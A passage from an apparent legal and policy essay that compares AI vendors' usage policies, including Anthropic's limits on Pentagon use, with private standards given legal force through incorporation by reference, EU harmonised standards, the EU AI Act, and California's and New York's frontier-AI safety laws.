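- **Openness.** Interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- **Balance.** A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- **Due process.** The body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
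- **Appeals.** Participants can bring procedural complaints to an impartial process.
- **Consensus.** The participants reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fairly considering objections.

A usage policy would fail nearly all of these tests. Anthropic considers some customers' feedback, but the vendor alone decides what the policy contains. A customer can appeal a ban but not the wording of the rule behind it. Failing them would not automatically disqualify the policy, because OMB lets agencies use other private standards when no suitable consensus standard exists.

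OMB's definition of "standard" is a bigger obstacle because it excludes "professional standards of personal conduct" and "institutional codes of ethics." A requirement that a model transcribe speech with a certain accuracy would be a technical standard, but a ban on ranking tips from the public is closer to a code of conduct for detectives. OMB also advises agencies that measurement and test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that include "factors that are less objective." On that reasoning, Anthropic's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons would need less scrutiny than its claim that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, because engineers can test the first.

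Under the circular, an agency that uses a private standard still decides what level of risk is acceptable and balances that risk against cost. OMB also expects agencies to take part in standards bodies when this serves the public interest and they can afford it. Officials may therefore help draft a standard years before they consider adopting it, but no agency has a seat on the committee that revises a vendor's usage policy.

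A year before the 1995 law, Congress had told agencies to prefer commercial products, which led them to accept sellers' customary licences. Congress cared how private bodies wrote the standards that agencies used, but not how sellers wrote their licences, presumably because a licence seemed to affect only the purchase. Usage policies reach agencies through the licence, so no official has to ask how the seller wrote them.

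### Why agencies adopt a dated edition

Part 51 limits each incorporation to the approved edition, so "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." If the committee rewrites its helmet standard next year, employers must keep following the 2014 edition until OSHA amends its rule.

If a law automatically adopted each new edition of a private standard, the committee that writes the standard could change the law without a decision by any public official, which is the problem the private nondelegation doctrine addresses. The changes would also bypass the notice and comment that the original rule went through. State courts objected to this kind of delegation early. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a statute that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, a private document. The court wrote that if legislators wanted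 one of the code's rules to be law, they should copy it into a bill and pass it. Courts later became more willing to let laws cite an existing edition, but many still reject laws that adopt future editions automatically.

Some courts make an exception when the private body sets its standards mainly for purposes other than their legal effect. For example, a state may require its lawyers to have attended a school accredited by the American Bar Association, even though the association keeps changing its list. An AI vendor could argue that the exception covers its usage policy, which it writes for millions of customers and not to regulate one state's benefits claimants. The argument is weaker if the vendor gains from the policy's legal effect.

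The fixed editions of standards cited in rules go out of date. NIST has listed a federal rule on electric toys that cites the 1971 edition of the National Electrical Code. OMB wants agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, but a review requires staff, and updating a rule usually requires another rulemaking.

Congress tried a compromise for cribs, toddler beds and other infant products in 2011. When ASTM revises a standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has adopted, the new version ordinarily becomes law after 180 days, even if the commission does nothing. But the commission receives notice of the revision and can block it by deciding within 90 days that it does not improve safety. A county that accepted Anthropic's terms "as updated" has less protection, since its only way to refuse a revision is to stop using Claude.

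### Interested authors

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most states have adopted in part. In 1971 a New York gas company began buying a new type of fuel cutoff from Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer. Fuel cutoffs are safety devices that turn off a boiler when its water runs low. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market, sat on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, complied.

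ASME's staff referred the letter to the chairman, who wrote the answer himself. The answer implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap value. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the society had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The Court reasoned that an organization with so much influence over the economy should have a strong incentive to police the people who speak for it.

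Two men took advantage of the power to interpret the code, which nobody had tampered with, and the full committee did not see their answer until the damage had begun. A vendor's power to decide what "surveillance" means could be misused in a similar way, particularly if the vendor answered each agency privately.

*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned steel companies that exploited the National Fire Protection Association's open procedures to block a competing product. The association was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its National Electrical Code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube's recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and the proposal lost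 by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube argued that it had only been lobbying for a change in the law, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with an economic interest in restraining competition. The Court did not treat the association as a legislature, even though states and cities routinely enacted its code with little change.

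An AI vendor writes its usage policy without a committee that anyone could pack, and its interest in the policy is obvious. That makes this kind of deception less likely, but it also excludes other interests that might have resisted the vendor's. The manufacturers in these cases could sue under antitrust law because they had lost business to a rival, but a benefits claimant who objected to a usage policy would have no comparable claim.

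### Ratings, hospitals and power lines

Financial regulators relied on private judgments about particular investments. From the 1930s, American bank regulators used credit ratings to limit which bonds banks could buy, and in 1975 the SEC began letting brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Regulators wrote these rules, but a rating agency could change what a bank was allowed to own by downgrading a bond. The companies that issued the bonds usually paid for the ratings.

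Regulators' reliance on credit ratings worked out badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The government's inquiry commission found that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. In section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), Congress told federal agencies to replace ratings with their own standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still deleting references to ratings in 2023. Investors continue to use ratings, but bank regulators now expect banks to assess whether a borrower can repay rather than rely on a rating alone.

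A county that automatically denied every claim its AI vendor flagged as fraudulent would repeat the regulators' mistake.

Hospitals had an even more direct role in judging themselves. Under the 1965 law that created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission counted as meeting most of Medicare's health and safety conditions. Associations of doctors and hospitals had founded the commission, and hospitals paid for its inspections. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, compared the commission's inspections with those of state inspectors at 500 accredited hospitals. The state inspectors found serious problems at 157 of the hospitals, and the commission had missed such problems at 123 of those.

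In 2008 Congress ended the commission's special status. Since 2010 the commission has had to apply to the Medicare agency for approval lasting up to six years, as competing accreditors already did. Congress kept the private inspectors but added a public check on them, and the commission still inspects most hospitals. The check works because state inspectors can visit the same wards. But outsiders cannot easily repeat a vendor's review of how an agency uses its model, because they rarely have access to the prompts.

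The electricity industry had the opposite problem. Its reliability council, NERC, had voluntary standards but no legal power to punish companies that ignored them. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failures spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005, Congress let NERC enforce standards, but only those that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved as reasonable and in the public interest.

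In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC proposed and held back the rest. It can return a standard to NERC or order NERC to write one about a particular problem, but it cannot write the text itself. NERC must also file notice of any fine with FERC, and the fine cannot take effect until the 31st day after the filing, which gives FERC time to review it. This delay would satisfy part of Judge Duncan's objection in the horseracing case, that public review came after the private body had already acted.

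### Who can read the law

People often have to pay a private body to read a standard they are legally required to follow. Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*, considers this loss of access to the law the greatest challenge of incorporating standards by reference. Government offices traditionally addressed it by keeping a copy on file, but a contractor in Texas can't easily consult a copy in Washington. Standards bodies say they charge for standards to fund their work. ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, according to LawNext.

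Peter Veeck, who ran a website about north Texas, paid $72 for a copy of a model building code and posted it as the law of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. The code's publisher objected. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the full Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck by nine votes to six, holding that when the towns enacted the code, it entered the public domain as their law. But the majority distinguished a model code, written for governments to enact, from an outside standard that a law merely cites.

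The Supreme Court has not settled the copyright status of privately written standards that become law. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), it held by five votes to four that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations to its official code, because legislators cannot own what they write as part of their job. That reasoning does not apply to standards written by a private body, which is not a legislator.

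Lower courts have therefore relied on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, could post standards that governments had incorporated into law. ASTM and the other plaintiffs had not shown that years of free copies had hurt their sales.

UpCodes, a startup that runs a searchable library of building codes, tested whether a business could do the same. In 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards without a licence, and ASTM asked for an order to take them down while the lawsuit continued. The Third Circuit refused on April 7, 2026. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the judges reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to promote good practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the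 law is. The judges also let UpCodes copy the explanatory notes, because they can help readers understand what the law requires.

The effect on ASTM's sales was harder to judge because ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards with newer versions, and the court did not know how much of ASTM's income came from standards that are part of the law. The judges acknowledged that heavy losses could discourage ASTM from writing new standards, which would also harm the public. In *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, the Copyright Alliance objects that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. The ruling is preliminary, so ASTM could still win with better evidence about its sales.

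Usage policies are more accessible to the public than many privately written standards. Vendors publish them free because they earn their money from the models and have no reason to charge for the text. The exceptions negotiated for particular agencies are less accessible. OpenAI, for example, has released only excerpts of its contract with the Pentagon.

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

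The European Union gives private standards legal effect without requiring companies to follow them. An EU law on toys, for example, sets broad safety requirements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a European standards organization such as CEN, a private association of national standards bodies, to write the technical details. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the text in the EU's *Official Journal*, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a toy made to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may prove that its toy is safe another way, but this is usually harder and more expensive. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference from the journal.

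The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the legal status of a harmonised standard after the floors of a Dublin youth centre cracked. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell, in the stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. Their contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that it could, because the standard "forms part of EU law" even though a private body wrote it. The judges relied on the Commission's control over the process, from requesting the standard to publication in the Official Journal.

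In the earlier *Fra.bo* case (2012), the Court looked instead at a private body's power over a market. The DVGW, a German association for the gas and water industry, had certified copper pipe fittings made by the Italian company Fra.bo. It later cancelled the certificate because Fra.bo had not submitted a report on a new 3,000-hour test. German law presumed that certified fittings were acceptable, and sellers could hardly find customers for uncertified ones. The Court held that the DVGW had to follow the EU's rules on the free movement of goods, which ordinarily bind governments, because in practice it controlled access to the German market.

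*Fra.bo* is less protective of private bodies than *Tarkanian*, in which the US Supreme Court doubted that even a private monopolist would become a state actor by putting pressure on a state agency. But German law gave legal effect to the DVGW's certification. A vendor whose usage policy has no such effect would be harder to bring within *Fra.bo*, and the person objecting would usually be a police force or a claimant rather than an importer shut out of a market.

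The Court of Justice ruled on public access to standards in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). The two groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in letting people read the standards because they were part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, so standards bodies may still object if someone republishes them.

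### The missing step

In each of these systems, a public body decides to give the private text or judgment legal effect. OSHA issues a rule, a city enacts a code, FERC approves a reliability standard, and the Commission publishes a reference. Voters can blame that body for its decision, and opponents can challenge the decision in court. The decision can be careless, as it was when regulators accepted credit ratings that had not yet been issued, but Congress could still see which rules relied on the ratings and order agencies to change them.

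Agencies do not adopt usage policies through a public process. A contracting officer may sign for a policy, which is an official act, but signing normally involves no public comment or published reasons. Under the vendor's standard terms, the signature may not even determine which version of the policy applies. The table compares usage policies with the other arrangements, including credit ratings as regulators used them before 2010.

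| Private rule or judgment | Who writes it | Who adopts it | Who can object | Who can read it | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard in a federal rule | A standards body's committee | An agency, one dated edition at a time | Committee participants, then anyone who comments on the rule | Buyers, visitors to a government office and users of free online copies | Government inspectors |
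| City building code | A private code council | State or city lawmakers | Participants in drafting, then residents | Anyone, where courts follow *Veeck* | Local building inspectors |
| Credit rating before 2010 | A rating agency | Financial regulators, in advance | Mainly the company that issued the bond | Investors, and often the public | Bank and securities regulators |
| Hospital accreditation | An accrediting body | The Medicare agency, for a limited term | Anyone who comments on the accreditor's application | Anyone can read Medicare's own conditions | The accreditor, with state inspectors checking a sample |
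| Electricity reliability standard | NERC | FERC | Industry participants, then anyone who comments to FERC | Anyone | NERC and regional bodies, subject to FERC's review |
| EU harmonised standard | A European standards organization | The Commission, by publishing a reference | Participants in drafting, member states and the European Parliament | Buyers, and people who request access | National authorities |
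| Usage policy | The vendor | Nobody by a public act; an official or employee accepts it with the purchase | The agency, if it has bargaining power | Anyone can read the published policy, but often not an agency's special terms | The vendor, if it can see how the agency uses the model |

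## AI laws that give company documents legal force

In some recent AI laws, legislatures give a company's document legal effect before the company has written it. The European Union's AI Act requires public authorities, among others, to follow instructions that an AI system's supplier will write. California and New York require the largest AI developers to keep safety promises that they write themselves.

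### Instructions that an agency must follow

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its "provider" and an organization that uses the system, such as a public authority, its "deployer". Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include those that authorities use to decide who qualifies for public benefits and several that police use in investigations. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use a high-risk system in accordance with the provider's instructions. The EU amended much of the Act in 2026 but did not change the wording of this duty, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

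Suppose a benefits office in Ghent buys a system that recommends whether to grant housing aid. According to the provider's instructions, the system is for new applications only, it is less accurate for self-employed people, and a caseworker must read the file before any refusal. If the office ran old cases through the system to find people to cut off, it would violate the instructions and therefore the Act. The national authority that supervises AI systems could step in even if the provider had no objection.

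The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the provider's instructions must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's safety or rights, and the measures for human oversight. But the provider chooses the intended purpose and can add other content to the instructions.

Article 26 still lets the deployer decide how to organize its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use of the system and tell the provider and the supervising authority. If the Ghent office noticed a run of wrongful refusals, it could not excuse them by saying it had followed the instructions.

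The provider can rewrite the instructions without anyone's permission. For most high-risk uses, including benefits decisions, the provider itself checks that the system and its documents comply with the Act, and it must check again after a substantial change to the system. Supervising authorities can ask for the documents later and order corrections.

A private deployer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The Ghent office might face no fine, because *Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies. Germany's data protection law, for example, exempts most public authorities from fines. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also allows warnings and other non-monetary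 measures, which would suit a benefits office better.

### How usage policies enter the Act

The AI Act mentions usage policies only as documents that the vendor must disclose. *Annex XI* (Prighter) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to include "the acceptable use policies applicable" in the technical file it keeps for regulators. *Annex XII* (European Commission) also requires the developer to give these policies to companies that build the model into their own systems, but neither annex requires anyone to obey them.

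A usage policy could still become binding indirectly. If the Ghent system runs on Claude, the prime contractor that built it might copy Anthropic's human review requirement into the instructions for use to avoid breaching its own agreement with Anthropic. The office would then have a statutory duty to follow a rule that Anthropic wrote. A court might limit Article 26 to instructions about using a system safely and properly, which would probably include human review but not a purely commercial restriction, such as a ban on training competing models.

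An agency that uses an ordinary chatbot for high-risk work may itself become the provider. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on that role. A police force that set up Claude to judge the reliability of evidence could therefore have to write the instructions itself and take on the provider's other duties. The original supplier must normally provide information and technical access, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

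Anthropic's ban on using its AI to suggest decisions in criminal investigations might count as such a statement. If so, a sentence in a usage policy would release the vendor from a legal duty to help a public body. This exemption became more valuable in 2026, when the EU made breaches of that duty subject to fines.

### Military exclusion and start dates

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would probably have fallen outside the AI Act if it had happened in Europe. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," regardless of who carries out the activity. The exclusion does not cover ordinary police work, but an essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, says national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. A counterterrorism unit that works with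 both the police and an intelligence service might have to follow a provider's instructions for some of its searches but not others.

No agency has to comply with Article 26 yet. The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but the amending law postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. If the Ghent office installs its system in 2027 and the provider never redesigns it, the office could have almost three years longer to comply than an office that buys the same system in 2028.

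### The European standards

One reason for the postponement was that private standards bodies had not finished their work. An AI provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, as is a toy maker that follows one. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, to write the AI standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

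The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers quality management in organizations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it gained legal effect on October 14, when the Commission published a reference to it. The other requested standards were still in development a week later. EN 18286 is about how a provider runs its business, so it gives the Ghent office little protection against badly chosen instructions. A standard on human oversight would matter more to the office, because the provider does not yet have a harmonised standard for checking its oversight instructions.

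There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found the bodies working on AI "heavily skewed towards the tech industry." The group objected that companies were helping to write, behind closed doors, the rules on how their own products should protect fundamental rights. It then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Commission replied that it reviews each harmonised standard before citing it. That review is a real check on the finished text, but it does not show outsiders which arguments the committees rejected. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho sided at least partly with the critics in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, but she cannot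 force the Commission to act.

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code write their own safety frameworks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must describe, among other things, who in the company oversees risks, who owns them and who provides assurance that the company is managing them.

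### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a similar document compulsory. A developer of the most powerful models whose annual revenue is above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it does not follow its own framework, even if nobody is harmed and no other law required the step it skipped. It commits a separate violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties.

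SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly leaves the commitments to the company, so a developer can reduce its risk of breaking them by promising little. It can also change its commitments without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer that no longer wants to run a particular safety test can therefore drop it legally, but only after amending the framework.

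New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to model it on California's law. Under both laws, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework. New York also adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, but a developer can revise its framework without the office's consent.

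Neither state's law requires an agency to obey a framework, though both could affect what a vendor is willing to offer an agency. If a vendor's framework promised to block certain questions about pathogens for every customer, the vendor would violate SB 53 by lifting the block for a county health laboratory without disclosing it. To make the exception legally, the vendor would have to amend the framework and then explain the change publicly, which might make it less willing to grant exceptions. Federal agencies have more leverage because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. An "any lawful use" clause might create such a conflict.

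### Colorado's abandoned defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave a company accused of a violation a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and otherwise complied with a recognized framework. The law named the latest versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and of ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard from the private International Organization for Standardization. Their publishers could therefore change the conditions of the defence by updating them, without any decision by the state.

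Colorado no longer has that defence, because it postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. The new version, which applies from January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to correct errors and seek human review. Texas still has a similar defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

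| Law | Text written outside the legislature | Who must follow it | Who can change it | Who reviews a change | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Provider's instructions for use | Deployers, including agencies | The provider | Usually no public body in advance | €15 million or 3% of turnover; each member state decides for public bodies |
| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Vendor's usage policy | Nobody, under the Act; the vendor must disclose it | The vendor | Nobody in advance | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for a vendor that fails to disclose it |
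| EU AI Act, harmonised standards | Standard from CEN and CENELEC | Nobody; providers may choose to | The standards bodies | The Commission, before it cites the new edition | None for choosing another method |
| California's SB 53 | Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer, with published reasons | Nobody in advance | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer, with published reasons | Nobody in advance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
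| Colorado's 2024 law (replaced) | NIST and ISO documents | Nobody; compliance supported a defence | NIST and ISO | Nobody in Colorado | None for choosing not to follow them |

### Statutory instructions and contract terms

The state laws hold a company to what it has said, which is hard to describe as private government. Article 26, by contrast, binds someone other than the company that wrote the document. Without the AI Act, the supplier of the Ghent system could not make it illegal to ignore its instructions. A public body gave it that power, which a supplier does not get from the ordinary sale of a model.

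The agency's consent also matters less than it does under a contract. The two sides to a contract can agree to drop a term, and if the agency breaks one, the vendor may decide not to complain. The Ghent office cannot negotiate an exemption from Article 26, and the supervising authority can enforce the duty even if the provider would prefer not to upset its customer. The provider could also revise the instructions so that two caseworkers must read each file instead of one. It is not entirely clear that a revision binds an office that already has the system, but if the provider updates the software online, the instructions that accompany the update probably apply. The office would then need more staff to comply with the law, although no public official had chosen the new requirement.

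EU law has its own limit on delegating power to outsiders. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, could not give private bodies wide discretion over a scheme for subsidizing scrap metal. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under its supervision. A challenger could argue that the number of officials who must review a refusal is a policy choice that *Meroni* reserves for public bodies. The EU would probably answer that the provider is only explaining how its product works, and that Article 13 specifies what it must explain.

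Product safety law supports that answer. In the United States, it is illegal to use a pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling," and a county that sprays for mosquitoes has to follow the manufacturer's label just as a farmer does. OSHA requires employers who use certified electrical equipment to follow the instructions that come with its certification. Few people would say that these manufacturers therefore govern farmers or employers. The manufacturer knows how the product fails, and a legislature could not write instructions for every product on the market.

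This is a good reply for most of what Article 13 covers. If a provider has found that its system makes more mistakes about self-employed applicants, the Ghent office should take that into account, and it hardly matters that a private company wrote the warning. But the Environmental Protection Agency reviews a pesticide label before the product goes on sale and must approve significant changes to it, whereas no public body has to approve the Ghent instructions. Testing can also settle how much to spray per acre more easily than how much human attention a claimant deserves before losing housing aid. The provider has a reason to ask for a lot of human attention, because the office pays for the caseworkers and the provider can point to the instruction if a refusal turns out to be wrong.

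## Who should decide what the state may do with AI

A rule requiring two caseworkers to read every refusal of housing aid could be good even if a software company wrote it. Objections to usage policies often confuse whether a rule works with who had the right to make it. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, separated these two questions in his work on the European Union, which also makes rules for people who feel they had little say in them.

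Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to explain Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens or their representatives helping to make a rule, and output legitimacy comes from the rule solving the problem. Schmidt adds "throughput legitimacy," which comes from fair procedure and depends on whether decision makers answer for what they decide, whether the public can get information, and whether outside groups get a hearing.

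If a county council votes to have a person review every cut in benefits, the rule has input legitimacy even if it wastes money. The same rule in a vendor's usage policy might prevent just as many wrongful cuts, but no voter or representative chose it. The vendor offers some fair procedure by publishing the policy and announcing changes. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that participation and results can partly make up for each other, but that good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, though bad procedure can discredit both. If this is right, a vendor that publishes its policy and answers appeals promptly still has to justify the policy by its results.

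### Leaving it to elected government

David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, objects to Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon mainly because the public had no part in setting them. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) calls the limits "reverse regulation" because a private firm sets the terms on which a public institution may use an important technology. He agrees with both limits and accepts that such terms are legal. But he thinks Anthropic's leaders, whom voters cannot remove, made a decision for almost 350 million Americans that belonged to Congress.

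Gantt even considers this a greater threat to democracy than ordinary lobbying, because a company that claims to act for everyone takes over the public's role. That seems wrong, because an oil company that lobbies successfully gets a law that applies to everyone, while Anthropic's terms applied only to Claude.

Gantt is more persuasive about how fragile the protection is. A new chief executive or board could quietly change the terms. Anthropic has already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it considers a model too dangerous to release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said the company did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead. Gantt also expects shareholders to make costly limits harder to keep once Anthropic goes public, although Fortune reported in October that the company's share structure would give public investors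 almost no control. The Pentagon dispute is mixed evidence. Anthropic lost a large customer rather than give up its last two limits, but it had already agreed to drop most of the others.

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) also wants legislation but has more sympathy for the vendor, and he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. He also thinks a president in 2029 should be free to drop an AI supplier if, say, Elon Musk's xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic's refusal would dislike xAI's, so the example is a good test of whether they support a vendor's right to set limits or only the limits Anthropic set.

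Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military has to disclose. Unlike a vendor's limit, a statute would still apply after the military changed suppliers.

Congress, often called too slow to set these rules, began to act in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. In July, the Arms Control Association reported a Senate panel's approval in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But a panel's approval is an early step, and Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in proposals from members of Congress.

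Administration officials also appeal to democracy, but they want the executive to decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may refuse to do business with the government, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He wants the people most accountable to the public to set the terms of war. If a supplier's hesitation causes an operation to fail, voters can punish the president but cannot vote out the supplier.

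This is a good argument against vendors but a weaker one against Congress, because members of Congress also face elections and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. The two branches differ more in how openly they decide. Congress usually debates and votes in public, while officials may decide how to use a model on a classified network without anyone outside knowing, and voters can't punish a president for something they never hear about. Thayer's complaint about embedded vendors also doesn't fit Anthropic well, because the Pentagon knew about both limits when it started using Claude. It would fit a vendor that tightened its terms after an agency had come to depend on its product.

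### What "any lawful use" leaves open

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department's lawyers interpret the law, and the vendor agrees not to impose a stricter view if they conclude that a use is legal. But the clause adds nothing to the law, so it doesn't fill any legal gaps.

Agencies buy phone location records and other personal data from brokers, for example. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, points out that analysing such data at scale used to be too slow and difficult. That difficulty protected people even where no statute did, and AI has removed much of it. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rule out the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the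 Pentagon refused.

Congress never voted to allow this kind of surveillance, but an agency that relies on "any lawful use" can treat the absence of a prohibition as permission. Officials might answer that somebody has to decide until Congress acts, and that they at least work for an elected president. This is a fair answer to a vendor that wants to decide instead, but a poor one to a senator who asks why the department cannot wait for Congress.

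### The right to refuse

A vendor can defend its limits without claiming authority over the state, just as a printer doesn't need a democratic mandate to turn down a government pamphlet. Rozenshtein accepts this and proposes that Anthropic keep its limits while the Pentagon finds another vendor, so that "neither side gets to conscript the other."

Anthropic also appealed to conscience. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values." Catholic moral theologians and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. The people who build a company's models certainly have consciences, even if it seems odd to say that the company has one. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used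 AI to produce battlefield intelligence. Google withdrew, so its employees no longer had to take part. The Pentagon still got its programme, because, as *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts, Palantir took over the contract.

The other defence is that vendors know their models best. The Internet Governance Project argues that companies often notice risks before governments do. It wants companies to have a larger role in governing AI and legal protection from retaliation when they refuse unreasonable demands. Vendors' knowledge of their models supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism," a political judgment that no test of the model could confirm or refute.

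Vendors also know less about an agency's work than the agency does. The Internet Governance Project itself criticizes Anthropic's built-in controls as crude, citing the CDC, whose staff had good reason to ask about pathogens.

### Private limits as a stopgap

Some people who would prefer a statute still want vendors to keep their restrictions in place until Congress passes one, because they care about results. If the law allows an agency to analyse everyone's movements, a contract that forbids it may be the only protection people have this year.

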